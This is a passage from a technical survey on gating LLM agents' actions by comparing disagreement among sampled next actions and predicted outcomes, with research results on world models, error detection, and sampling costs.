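*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes UPS, a system that checks a robot arm's plans before the arm moves. The robot's policy proposes ten movement plans, and a world model generates a video of each plan's predicted result. Very short videos look too similar to compare, so the policy and the world model take turns until each video covers a whole phase of the task, such as placing a cup.

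A Gemini model then describes each video in words, such as "The robot puts the cup in the left bin." The program merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above". Another Gemini model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each option is what the user asked for.

UPS predicts only one outcome for each plan, so it does not measure disagreement among outcomes. Its options differ because the plans differ. UPS gets the verifier's probabilities over these options by asking the model for them rather than by counting repeated votes, and then calibrates them.

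The calibration uses conformal prediction, as in KnowNo, the earlier system for robots that ask for help. KnowNo needs only one acceptable option to survive, whereas UPS tries to keep all of them. Suppose two options are acceptable in a practice scenario and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. KnowNo's rule scores the scenario by the higher probability, and UPS scores it by the lower one. UPS therefore ends up with a more lenient threshold, so that an unclear instruction leaves both options in place and the robot asks instead of guessing. The surviving options determine what happens:

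| Surviving options | Response |
|---|---|
| One predicted result | Carry out a plan that leads to it |
| More than one option | Ask the user what they want |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask a person to steer the arm, and learn from the correction |

The verifier was overconfident at first, especially when all ten plans led to the same result. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and every plan uses the right-hand hole. A verifier may overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $\mathcal{L}$ and combine them:

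$$P(y \mid \text{descriptions}, \mathcal{L}) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \text{descriptions}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

If the verifier gives a 70% chance that the user is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets a probability of about 0.7 and "none of the above" gets about 0.3. If the threshold is 0.25, both options are above it, so the robot asks. Step-by-step reasoning without this structure worked badly, and in some tests it made the robot ask almost every time.

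In one experiment, a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, given 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. On the ambiguous ones, the policy alone succeeded 35% of the time and an uncalibrated verifier 50%. UPS reached 65% by asking questions, and 80% after it had also learned from human corrections. Each of these increases is a difference of only three trials. The uncalibrated verifier chose a plan that failed in 8 of the 20 ambiguous trials, and UPS did so in 2 before it learned from corrections.

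Yuan and colleagues also compared UPS with EnsembleDAgger, the robotics gate on disagreement about actions. The table gives the average share of steps at which a person intervened:

| Task | UPS | EnsembleDAgger | A person watches and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 26% | 6% |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 5.8% | 27% | 20% |

UPS compares predicted outcomes instead of movements, so it avoids false alarms when there are several good ways to grasp a cup. The evaluation somewhat favors UPS, because answering a question counts as only a single step of human effort.

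UPS assumes that the world model's videos and their descriptions are correct. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan will insert the block, the robot will carry out the plan with high confidence. A developer could guard against this by sampling several predicted outcomes for each plan and checking whether they agree.

### Predicting how a program will run

AI research agents write programs that train machine-learning models, and a single run can take hours. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what such a program will print, including error messages and its score on validation data. The training set contained 497,056 programs with records of their runs, more than half of which crashed.

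MLE-World reads its confidence from one predicted distribution and does not sample repeatedly. The first token of each prediction is the type of ending, which is either a clean run or one of 81 other classes, such as a particular error. The model gives every class a probability, and the confidence is the largest:

$$p_{\max} = \max_c\, p(c \mid \text{program, data, time limit})$$

Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance that a program runs cleanly, a 30% chance of one error and a 10% chance of another. The confidence is then 0.6. A single token names each outcome, so these probabilities can be read directly from the model, as with ALFWorld's fixed commands. Repeated sampling would only give a noisy estimate of them. Free-text predictions, such as a customer's reply, still need sampling and clustering.

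The confidence covers only how the run ends, so it can be high for a program that will finish even when the score is hard to predict. Ko and colleagues still found that predicted scores, like predicted errors and printed output, were more often right when the confidence was higher. Overall, the predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models they prompted to do the same job.

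The gate runs a program when confidence is low, and otherwise uses the prediction in place of a run. The rule for deleting files or cancelling bookings is the reverse, with low confidence holding the action back. The difference is that running a program in this setting is harmless and shows the actual outcome, whereas an agent considering an irreversible action has to get its evidence another way.

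Ko and colleagues set different confidence thresholds for predicted successes and failures, because a failing program usually stops within seconds while a successful one trains to the end. With a success threshold of 0.50, the agent would accept a clean run predicted with confidence 0.6 and skip the real one. Some versions of the agent had a failure threshold of 0.83, so they would run the program if they predicted an error with that same 0.6 confidence. The agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score, since it may become the final submission, and never runs one that it expects to exceed the time limit.

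They tested the gate on 17 machine-learning competitions, with three runs per task and a limit of 12 hours. At each step the agent wrote several programs and used their predicted output to choose or build one:

| How the agent used the predictions | Average percentile without gate | With gate | Hours of real execution without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
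| Revise a program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Compare programs in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Combine several programs | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Take the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Add a bonus for uncertainty | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

The gate cut real execution by 30–40%. Its effect on quality is less clear, because only the gain for combining programs (4.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3) is hard to explain by chance. In a separate test with an 8-hour limit, the confidence gate reached a similar final percentile to a gate that skipped runs at random, but with 19% less real execution, so the confidence score helped pick which runs to skip.

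In the last row of the table, the agent favors uncertain programs by adding a bonus to their predicted scores, because the model's predictions may be too low. In a separate comparison, the average percentile was 45.4 with a bonus and 38.6 without one. Such a bonus makes sense only where a failed attempt is harmless.

These results come from tasks the model was trained on, although the programs were new. On three unfamiliar tasks, it predicted the output correctly only 53.3% of the time, which was still better than the larger models. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

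### Outcomes that really vary

A customer asked to check a phone setting may reply that it is right, that it is wrong, or that they can't find it. Even a perfect model cannot always predict which. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict such replies in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the simulated customer can also use tools.

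The model reasons about an action and then predicts one next observation. It earns a reward if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real observation, as measured by a separate model that places similar texts near each other. The allowed distance is 0.2 in ALFWorld and 0.4 for customers' replies, because the replies vary much more. For structured replies from tools, the reward depends on word overlap, since a missing field may hardly change the measured meaning.

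In one example, a customer cannot send picture messages, and the agent explains how to check the settings. The model's reasoning lists several possible replies, including that the settings are right or that the customer cannot find them. Its final prediction includes only one, that the settings are right but messages still fail, which is what the customer reports. To measure outcome disagreement, a developer would have to sample several complete predictions or ask the model to list the possible replies with their probabilities.

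Training of this kind can also hide disagreement. Suppose customers give reply A 60% of the time and reply B 40% of the time. A model that always predicts A receives the reward 60% of the time, while one that predicts A and B as often as they occur receives it $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, of the time. The reward therefore favours always predicting A, and repeated samples would then agree even though the reply is uncertain. A penalty for moving far from the original model limits this effect. MLE-World's training avoids it by maximising the log probability the model assigns to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model gives A 60% and B 40%.

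Training raised the share of single predictions that contained everything critical to the task from 13% to 61% in τ²-bench and from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld. Human judges rated the predictions without knowing which model had made them.

The usefulness of a gate depends on which facts the model learned to predict. Yu and colleagues replaced the values in τ²-bench database records with descriptions of their type, so that the model would not memorise them. The model could learn that a lookup returns a name and a customer number without learning anything about a particular customer. If the decision to hold back an action depends on whether a particular booking is refundable, five predictions that correctly describe the form of the record would agree without showing whether it is.

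### Carrying doubt through imagined steps

When an agent predicts several steps ahead, each prediction is the starting point for the next, so an early error can make all the later predictions wrong. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes LucidWM, which tracks how far a predicted future has moved beyond the model's experience.

Their method separates what a model predicts from how much evidence supports the prediction. For each possible outcome the model produces an amount of evidence. If $S$ is the total and $W$ is a fixed constant, the *doubt* is

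$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}$$

With $W = 2$, suppose a model assigns evidence of 1.8 to one outcome and 0.2 to another. The total is 2, so the doubt is 0.50. If the evidence is instead 90 and 10, the doubt is only 0.02. The first outcome has 90% of the evidence in both cases, but the second prediction is based on far more experience. Training keeps evidence high for situations the agent has encountered and lowers it towards zero for others.

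The *trust* in a step is roughly $1 - u$, where $u$ is the doubt about that step, and the trust in a future is the product of the trust in each of its steps. If three steps have doubts of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.05, the trust in that future is $0.95 \times 0.50 \times 0.95$, or about 0.45. When the agent compares plans, a reward of 10 after those steps counts as about 4.5. One doubtful step lowers the value of everything that follows it, so the agent is less likely to choose a plan for a large reward that depends on uncertain predictions.

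LucidWM estimates its uncertainty in a single pass, without repeated samples. In one test, Wen and colleagues opened a sealed room in a maze after training. The probability that a view of the new room produced higher uncertainty than a familiar view was between 0.77 and 0.96 for four kinds of world model. When the entropy of the ordinary prediction was used instead, the probability was between 0.31 and 0.75, and below 0.5 for three of the four. Those three models made sharper predictions in the new room because its walls looked familiar. Repeated samples from a sharp prediction would agree, so outcome disagreement would also miss the change.

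The doubt was also used to stop an agent. When it stayed high for three frames, the agent stopped, turned round and then continued with its normal policy. In a dead end with repainted walls, the agent turned back early and reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without the rule. This comparison comes from a single pair of runs, but on the two altered maps, 143 of 145 such stops happened inside an area that had changed.

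Wen and colleagues tested LucidWM in games and simulated control tasks, not on language agents. An agent that can only sample text could multiply together the largest cluster's share at each imagined step, so shares of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 would give 0.48. But this penalises every disagreement, even one that doesn't affect the result, such as the order in which a search lists its flights. Sampling whole futures and clustering their final results avoids that, provided the program holds the later actions fixed too.

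### Does learning to predict make an agent act better?

Many developers train agents to predict observations, hoping they will then choose better actions. Yu and colleagues found that this training raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains come from better predictions.

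They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. One version earned rewards for predicting the real next observation. Another earned them for matching a real observation taken from a different situation, so it learned the wrong consequences. For the third, a coin flip decided each reward. These are the results in ALFWorld when the prompt listed the allowed commands:

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
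|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Real observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training with mismatched observations made the predictions much worse but kept almost 90% of the gain in single-attempt success, and training with coin flips kept nearly three quarters of it. Training with correct observations raised single-attempt success by only 3 to 7 points over the other kinds of training.

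When the prompt did not list the commands, training on real observations gave the lowest success rate in one attempt, at 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin flips. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, training on real observations gave a slightly higher success rate in one attempt but solved the fewest tasks over 64 attempts.

All three kinds of training led the agents to consider more alternatives before acting and to get stuck less often. In ALFWorld with listed commands, the share of steps spent repeating the same cycle of actions and observations fell from 24.7% to between 1.9% and 3.3%.

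Yu and colleagues had run a similar check and reached a different conclusion. They rewarded the model solely for using the right format, and success in ALFWorld rose only from 13.0% to 15.1%. The training algorithm may explain the difference. Both studies used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The model stops changing once every reply has the right format, because all the rewards are then equal, whereas coin flips keep producing unequal rewards that change the model.

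The audit shows that a developer cannot judge a world model by how well the trained agent performs. The agent trained on mismatched observations got nearly three quarters of its predictions wrong, yet it succeeded almost as often as the one trained on real observations. The audit did not test a gate that compares predictions before the agent acts, but a gate that relied on those predictions could easily stop safe actions and approve harmful ones.

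## How well does each kind of disagreement predict mistakes, and what does it miss?

A gate helps only if its score tends to be higher at mistakes than elsewhere. Researchers have tested this many times for disagreement about actions, usually by comparing whole runs, but hardly at all for disagreement about outcomes. The closest evidence on outcomes comes from Ko and colleagues, who computed a confidence score from a single distribution instead of repeated samples.

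### Comparing whole runs

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, by Aman Mehta, tests agents built on four models with 200 HotpotQA questions. Each agent could search for article titles, retrieve an article or submit an answer. It worked through every question ten times, which made 8,000 runs in all. Mehta compared questions on which an agent took at most two distinct sequences of actions with questions on which it took four or more:

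| Model | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | AUROC of the best measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |

The AUROCs are weaker evidence about disagreement among actions than they seem. Mehta reports the best measure for each model, which was the number of action sequences for Gemini but the entropy of the final answers for the other three models. An agent can compute that entropy only after finishing several runs.

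Hard questions also explain part of the gap, because they lead to both varied searches and wrong answers. Among questions that the four models usually got right, the gap shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. A score that only tracks difficulty can still be useful, since an agent doesn't know beforehand which questions are hard, but it won't show which step in a hard task is wrong.

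Agreement worked well as a filter for three of the models. When Claude, GPT-5 and Llama answered only if three runs gave the same answer, their accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points, to 87–88%, and they answered 54–62% of the questions. Gemini gained only about a point, because more than a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong.

A live agent often can't repeat whole runs. Mehta's tools only read a fixed collection of articles, so the tenth run starts from the same situation as the first. An agent that books flights would make a real booking in its first run, before it had a second to compare. It could compare runs only in a copy of the environment.

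### Four sets of tool-use tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared repeated runs with signals that take less compute. They used 200 tasks from BFCL-v4 and 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which cover an airline, a shop and a phone company. Five models each did every task once at temperature zero and then three times at 0.7. Bouchard and Chauhan tested how well each signal predicted whether the first run succeeded.

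One of the sampling scores compares the sets of tools that two runs used. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets, their similarity is

$$\frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

If one run finds a booking, reads the fare rules and cancels, while another does the same without reading the rules, their similarity is 2/3. Other scores compare how often each run uses each tool, or the order of the calls. Another score uses a separate language model to read two transcripts and decide whether they reached the same outcome.

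| What the score uses | Scores in the group | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 2 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Similarity of actions across runs | 4 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Similarity of final messages across runs | 1 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Same outcome across runs, according to the judging model | 1 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

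The average takes each group's best score for each model and dataset, which favours groups with more scores. Even so, token probabilities did worse than most of the alternatives. Three extra runs were only slightly better than one extra call in which the model assessed its own work.

No method worked in every setting. The judging model's comparisons had an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but 0.342 for gpt-4o-mini on the phone company tasks. The gpt-4o-mini agent succeeded only 11% of the time on those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures.

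Bouchard and Chauhan also tried predicting failure from the number of turns or tool calls in a run, assuming that failing runs are longer. On the airline tasks, one of these counts beat the best sampling score for three of the five models. With MiniMax-M3, for example, the number of turns had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best sampling score. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only 50 airline tasks. Even so, a gate that uses extra samples should at least outperform these counts, which don't require any.

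Whole-run disagreement can also reflect variation in the simulated customer's replies as well as the agent's uncertainty about actions, because each new run included a new conversation with the customer.

### Resampling a single step

Resampling the next action from a fixed history is the closest test to a live gate. Bouchard and Chauhan did this at 647 decision points in gpt-4o-mini's 50 airline runs. At each point, they sampled five actions without executing them and measured how often the samples used the same tool as the original run. The average agreement over a run predicted success with an AUROC of 0.588.

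They suggest that complete runs contain more information, because a single sampled action doesn't show whether the agent would later recover. Their data are too limited to show whether this is true. The best whole-run score for the same model and tasks was 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.81, and only 12 of the original runs succeeded.

The test also ignored the inputs to each tool, so cancelling the wrong booking counted as agreeing with cancelling the right one. This may be why the samples agreed 92% of the time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes that agents repeat their sequence of tools much more reliably than the inputs to those tools. If so, comparing only tool names hides most of the disagreement.

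Whether comparing actions' inputs as well as their names improves the prediction of mistakes depends on the setting. *GraphACM* (2026), which measures the consistency of agents' actions, reports an average AUROC of 0.811 when two actions must match in both name and inputs, and 0.794 when only the name counts. In ALFWorld, "go to" makes up 41–60% of steps, and the name alone doesn't show where the agent is going. In AppWorld, where agents used around 200 different functions, comparing only names worked slightly better. Strict matching there can count a trivial change in one input as a different decision.

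Agreement on early actions has been a poor predictor in other tests too. In τ²-bench, agreement on the first action was usually close to useless, because nearly every run starts with a message to the customer. Mehta found that agreement at the second step predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60.

These figures are low partly because of what the researchers used the scores to predict. An agent can make a mistake and recover, or choose well now and fail later. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked stated confidence and token probabilities through long web-research tasks. Halfway through, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, but by the end stated confidence reached 0.85.

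They attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another. In BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly changed direction in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence before its last change had almost no correlation with its final success. That confidence may have been accurate for the search the agent then gave up.

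A gate needs to catch a mistake at the current step, whether or not the agent would recover from it. *ReDAct* labeled individual steps, so its AUROC of 0.665 for semantic entropy is more relevant.

### Can an agent predict its customer?

Oh and colleagues tested signals that need no repeated sampling on the τ²-bench shop and phone-company tasks. They averaged each signal over all the agent's turns and used it to predict whether the run would fail:

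| Agent and tasks | Success | Token surprise (AUROC) | Token entropy (AUROC) | Stated confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shop | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, phone company | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, shop | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, phone company | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Many of these results are close to what guessing would produce. The last row is almost uninformative because Kimi-K2.5 failed only four of the 114 tasks. The signals had a statistically significant correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 on the phone-company tasks.

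Stated confidence has given very different results in other studies. Confidence at the final step did well in *Last Step Matters*. In Mehta's test, the model's rating after each run had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement between runs. So a developer can't assume that asking the model for its confidence is either a good or a bad substitute for sampling.

Oh and colleagues then looked at uncertainty about observations. A language model played the customer, so they could compute how improbable each message was under the model that wrote it. They computed the same quantity with the agent's model, given the conversation so far. The two sets of values differed markedly.

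Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, which clustering the sampled predictions by meaning would remove. Another likely cause is missing information. The customer's prompt contains instructions about what the customer wants, which the agent never sees, so extra samples from the agent's model can't supply them. This was true even in the half of the tests where Kimi-K2.5, which always played the customer, was also the agent.

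A gate can miss mistakes when the agent's predictions vary less than customers' real behaviour. Suppose customers accept a replacement half the time, but the agent predicts acceptance with 95% probability. The entropy of the real outcomes is 0.69 nats, while that of the agent's predictions is 0.20. If the agent samples five predictions, all five will be acceptance 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). The agent would then usually send the replacement without asking, and half of the customers wouldn't want it.

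Sampled predictions can also err in the opposite direction and vary more than customers' replies do. A developer should therefore compare the spread of sampled predictions with the spread of real replies before using the agent's model as a world model. The comparison has to cover individual steps, because averages over whole conversations, which Oh and colleagues compared, don't show whether the model can distinguish a predictable reply from an unpredictable one.

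A different prompt may help. An auxiliary model also received the conversation, with instructions to act as an impartial observer and predict the next message or tool result. In many cases its uncertainty was closer to that of the model playing the customer. This supports separating acting from predicting, at least in the prompt, though the experiment didn't test whether the better estimates would prevent any mistakes.

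### Disagreement without a mistake

Each signal can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Here are examples for an agent that handles returns for an online shop:

| | Samples differ, but nothing is wrong | Samples agree, but something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Three samples look up the order by email address and two ask for the order number. Either works. | All five samples refund the whole order, although only one item is faulty. |
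| Predicted outcome | Predictions differ on whether the courier will come on Tuesday or Wednesday. The customer is at home on both days. | All five predictions are of a refund to the customer's card, but the customer has closed that account. |

Oh and colleagues list as an open problem how to distinguish a free choice between valid actions from ignorance. Agents' tasks are rarely specified in full, so most steps allow more than one valid action.

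The number of available actions also affects the entropy. *STAPO* (2026), a training method for agents, gives two examples. In one, an agent with many permitted actions goes to "countertop 1", a sensible place to explore, but the probabilities are spread over so many options that a fixed threshold would flag the step. In the other, an agent with only 16 options makes a mistake. The entropy is high for that situation but low in absolute terms, so the same threshold would miss the mistake. *STAPO* therefore compares the entropy with a baseline for the current state.

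A gate that uses sampled votes could do something similar by recording the usual disagreement for each type of step. Choosing where to search would then have a higher threshold than confirming a payment. This wouldn't help when a familiar type of step has unusually many good options.

Sampled outcome predictions can disagree because the outcome itself is uncertain, as in the coin toss that *PlanU* (2025) uses as an example. If the agent offers a customer a choice between a refund and a replacement, predictions of the customer's choice should split, and that split is no reason to withhold the offer.

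Sampled outcome predictions can also vary in details that don't matter, such as which day the courier comes. If the clustering separates predictions that differ only in such details, the resulting disagreement will look like uncertainty about the world.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) shows that agreement can reveal little when the options are equally good or equally bad. The researchers saved points where an agent had run into trouble, tried three recovery actions from each one, and checked whether two separate batches of trials picked the same best action. With one trial per action in each batch, the batches agreed 31.8% of the time, and nearly all of that agreement came from ties between several actions. Agreement helps an agent choose only when some actions work and others don't.

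### Agreement on a mistake

Sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using trivia and science questions. They took each model's most likely answer and 15 further samples, and called a wrong answer *self-consistent* if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy separated self-consistent errors from right answers with an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. An AUROC near or below 0.5 is expected from the definition of a self-consistent error. For example, suppose the samples agree on every such error and on 90% of right answers. An error then ties with a right answer 90% of the time and has lower entropy the other 10%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.45.

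Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Sampling may therefore miss a growing share of mistakes as models improve. One comparison in Mehta's results for agents fits this pattern. Claude, the most accurate of the four models, took at most two distinct action sequences on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama.

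A failing agent can also repeat itself. In Bouchard and Chauhan's τ²-bench tests, the judging model found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs in which one did, and 40% of pairs in which neither did. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four runs. Its actions were slightly more similar on those tasks than on the ones it sometimes solved, so a gate based on action disagreement would have been slightly less likely to flag the tasks it always failed.

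Predicted outcomes have the same weakness, and choosing among actions can make it worse. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move at once. It samples several possible moves, a language model predicts the board after each, and the agent picks the move with the best predicted result. When the model didn't know the other players' moves, considering more options raised the predicted gain but not the real one. With more options, the agent is more likely to pick a move whose result the model has overestimated.

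### When one false belief silences both signals

Suppose a traveller in New York wants to cancel a flight, and the airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The booking record shows 20:00 UTC on Monday, which is 15:00 in New York. It is now 17:00 on Tuesday in New York, so 26 hours have passed. The model treats 20:00 as New York time and calculates that only 21 hours have passed.

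All five sampled actions are to cancel, and all five predicted outcomes are a full refund, so both entropies are zero. The traveller loses the fare because the policy and the world model made the same mistake about the time, and a gate that used both signals would have let the action through.

How many mistakes the two signals catch together depends on how often they miss the same ones. Suppose next-action disagreement misses 60% of an agent's mistakes and outcome disagreement misses 50%. If the misses are independent, both signals miss 30% of mistakes, so together they catch 70%. If outcome disagreement misses only mistakes that next-action disagreement also misses, together they catch 50%, no more than outcome disagreement catches alone.

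Researchers only partly understand how much the two roles share inside a model. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, trained a model first to predict observations in ALFWorld and then to complete tasks. Each stage changes the model's weights, and each change can be split into the input features it responds to and the output directions in which it changes the result.

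They then removed parts of the change from the second stage and tested the model again. The unaltered model succeeded on 87.0% of tasks like those in training. It succeeded on 83.6% when they kept only the part of the change that responded to the first stage's 500 main input features, and on 60.4% when they kept only the part that wrote to the first stage's 500 main output directions. Removing those output directions did no harm.

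Prediction and action therefore seem to use many of the same features of the history, but in different ways. If so, misreading a time in the history would tend to affect both, while a mistake in working out the consequences might affect only one. This evidence is indirect because Xu and colleagues studied success rates, not errors.

In the audit by Che and colleagues, models trained on the wrong observations predicted much worse than models trained on real ones but acted almost as well. This is a reason to expect the two kinds of disagreement to be partly independent, so asking for a prediction may expose a risk that the choice of action alone wouldn't.

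One remedy is to use a different model for the predictions. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They used this difference to improve error detection by training a small classifier on a second model's internal states while that model processed the first model's answer. In their tests, the second model helped most when it was larger and from a different family.

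The remedy may become less effective as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models and for pairs that shared a developer or base architecture. Tan and colleagues' low figure comes from one pair of older models from different developers, and it counts only errors that both models repeat in every sample.

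A second model also can't correct information that is missing or wrong in the history. If the booking record itself contained the wrong time, any model would predict a refund. The agent would have to check another source, and neither kind of disagreement would prompt it to.

### Testing both signals on the same steps

No published study appears to have scored next-action disagreement and outcome disagreement on the same steps. Bouchard and Chauhan leave out uncertainty about observations. *UProp* (2025), which tracks how uncertainty builds up over an agent's decisions, assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, so it has no outcome uncertainty to measure. The results for the two signals come from different models and tasks, so their AUROCs can't be compared directly.

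A direct comparison would need an environment that researchers can save and restore, such as a text game or a simulated shop. One model would do all the tasks, and the researchers would save the history and the state of the environment at several hundred steps. Some of these steps should be harmless searches and others payments, deletions or messages that the agent can't take back.

At each step, the model would propose one action. The researchers would sample more next actions from the same history, and separately sample predictions of what the proposed action would do. Both signals should get the same number of tokens, even if that means different numbers of samples. If an action with its reasoning takes 200 tokens and a prediction takes 400, a budget of 4,000 tokens allows 20 actions or 10 predictions. A third version could split the same budget between 10 actions and 5 predictions.

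Each step would need one label for the action and another for the prediction, because a good action can come with a bad prediction. The prediction is easier to label. Gao and colleagues compare each prediction for an executed action with the observation the environment returns. In ScienceWorld, their world model predicted 84–86% of observations exactly when it kept learning alongside the policy. When they stopped updating it, its accuracy fell from 81% to 68% as the policy changed. The test should therefore use steps that the current agent reaches.

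Exact matching would be too strict for a customer's reply, so the comparison should cover only the facts that matter to the task. If the result is random, the researchers would have to restore the state and repeat the action many times to check whether the predictions varied as much as the real results.

To label the action, researchers would restore the state, try the proposed action and its alternatives, and let the agent finish the task many times after each one. An action would count as wrong if it clearly lowered the chance of success or caused harm. This avoids penalising an agent for choosing one of several good options, but it takes a lot of computation. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% one takes about 80 runs per action. Testing two actions at each of 300 steps would therefore take about 48,000 runs.

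Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that only four evaluate individual turns, so existing benchmarks rarely supply labels for each step. A language model could label the steps instead, but it should come from a different developer than the agent's model, or it might share the agent's false beliefs.

The results should include the AUROC of each signal for each label, because next-action disagreement, for example, might predict wrong actions well and wrong predictions badly. The researchers should also report how often an action was wrong while both signals were zero. They should then repeat the test with another developer's model making the predictions, to measure how many of the shared errors a second model removes. Stated confidence, the number of turns so far and random interruptions would serve as baselines.

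AUROC treats all mistakes alike, so the comparison also needs a measure of harm. Suppose a gate interrupts the agent at $n$ steps. For each step $i$, the researchers would estimate the average loss if the agent goes ahead, $L_i^{\text{go}}$, and the average loss if it stops and a person or another model steps in, $L_i^{\text{stop}}$. The second figure includes the effort of the intervention and any damage it does. The harm avoided per interruption is

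$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{\text{go}} - L_i^{\text{stop}}\right)$$

Suppose two gates each interrupt 50 of 1,000 steps, that interrupting a mistaken step always prevents the mistake, and that interruptions have no drawbacks. The first gate catches 20 mistakes that would each have caused 1 unit of harm, so it prevents 0.4 units per interruption. The second catches only 5, but each would have caused 100 units, so it prevents 10 units per interruption. The second gate is far more useful, even though it finds fewer mistakes.

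## What does the sampling cost, and which should be sampled first?

A gate runs at every step, including the many where the agent is right, so the harm it prevents has to be weighed against the cost of sampling. Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output), and output tokens usually cost more.

### Output tokens

Suppose the agent samples $N$ next actions at a step, with an average length of $a$ tokens including any reasoning. The samples contain $M$ distinct actions, and the world model makes $K$ predictions of length $o$ for each one. The output for the step is

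$$C = N a + M K o$$

Take $N = 5$, $a = 150$, $K = 5$ and $o = 400$. The action samples then use 750 tokens per step, and predicting the result of one distinct action uses 2,000. In an episode of 20 steps, suppose the samples contain two distinct actions at 6 steps and only one at the other 14:

| What the program samples | Calculation | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Actions at every step | 20 × 5 × 150 | 15,000 |
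| Outcomes of every distinct action | (6 × 2 + 14 × 1) × 5 × 400 | 52,000 |
| Outcomes only where actions differ | 6 × 2 × 5 × 400 | 24,000 |

Including the action samples, predicting outcomes at every step takes 67,000 tokens, and predicting them only at steps where the sampled actions differ takes 39,000. An agent that samples one action per step and predicts no outcomes would write 3,000.

Predicting outcomes only where the sampled actions differ saves 28,000 tokens by skipping the predictions at the 14 unanimous steps (14 × 5 × 400). But a harmful action that all five samples propose then goes unchecked. For example, if they all propose deleting a build cache that a running job needs, the program never predicts what the deletion would do.

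A safer way to save tokens is to merge equivalent actions before predicting, so the model doesn't spend 2,000 tokens on a second wording of the same command. Another is to shorten the predictions. If the model only has to predict whether the traveller gets cash, a voucher or nothing, and can do so in 100 tokens, predicting everywhere uses 13,000 tokens instead of 52,000. The developer would have to check that the shorter reasoning doesn't make the predictions worse.

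### Input tokens and waiting time

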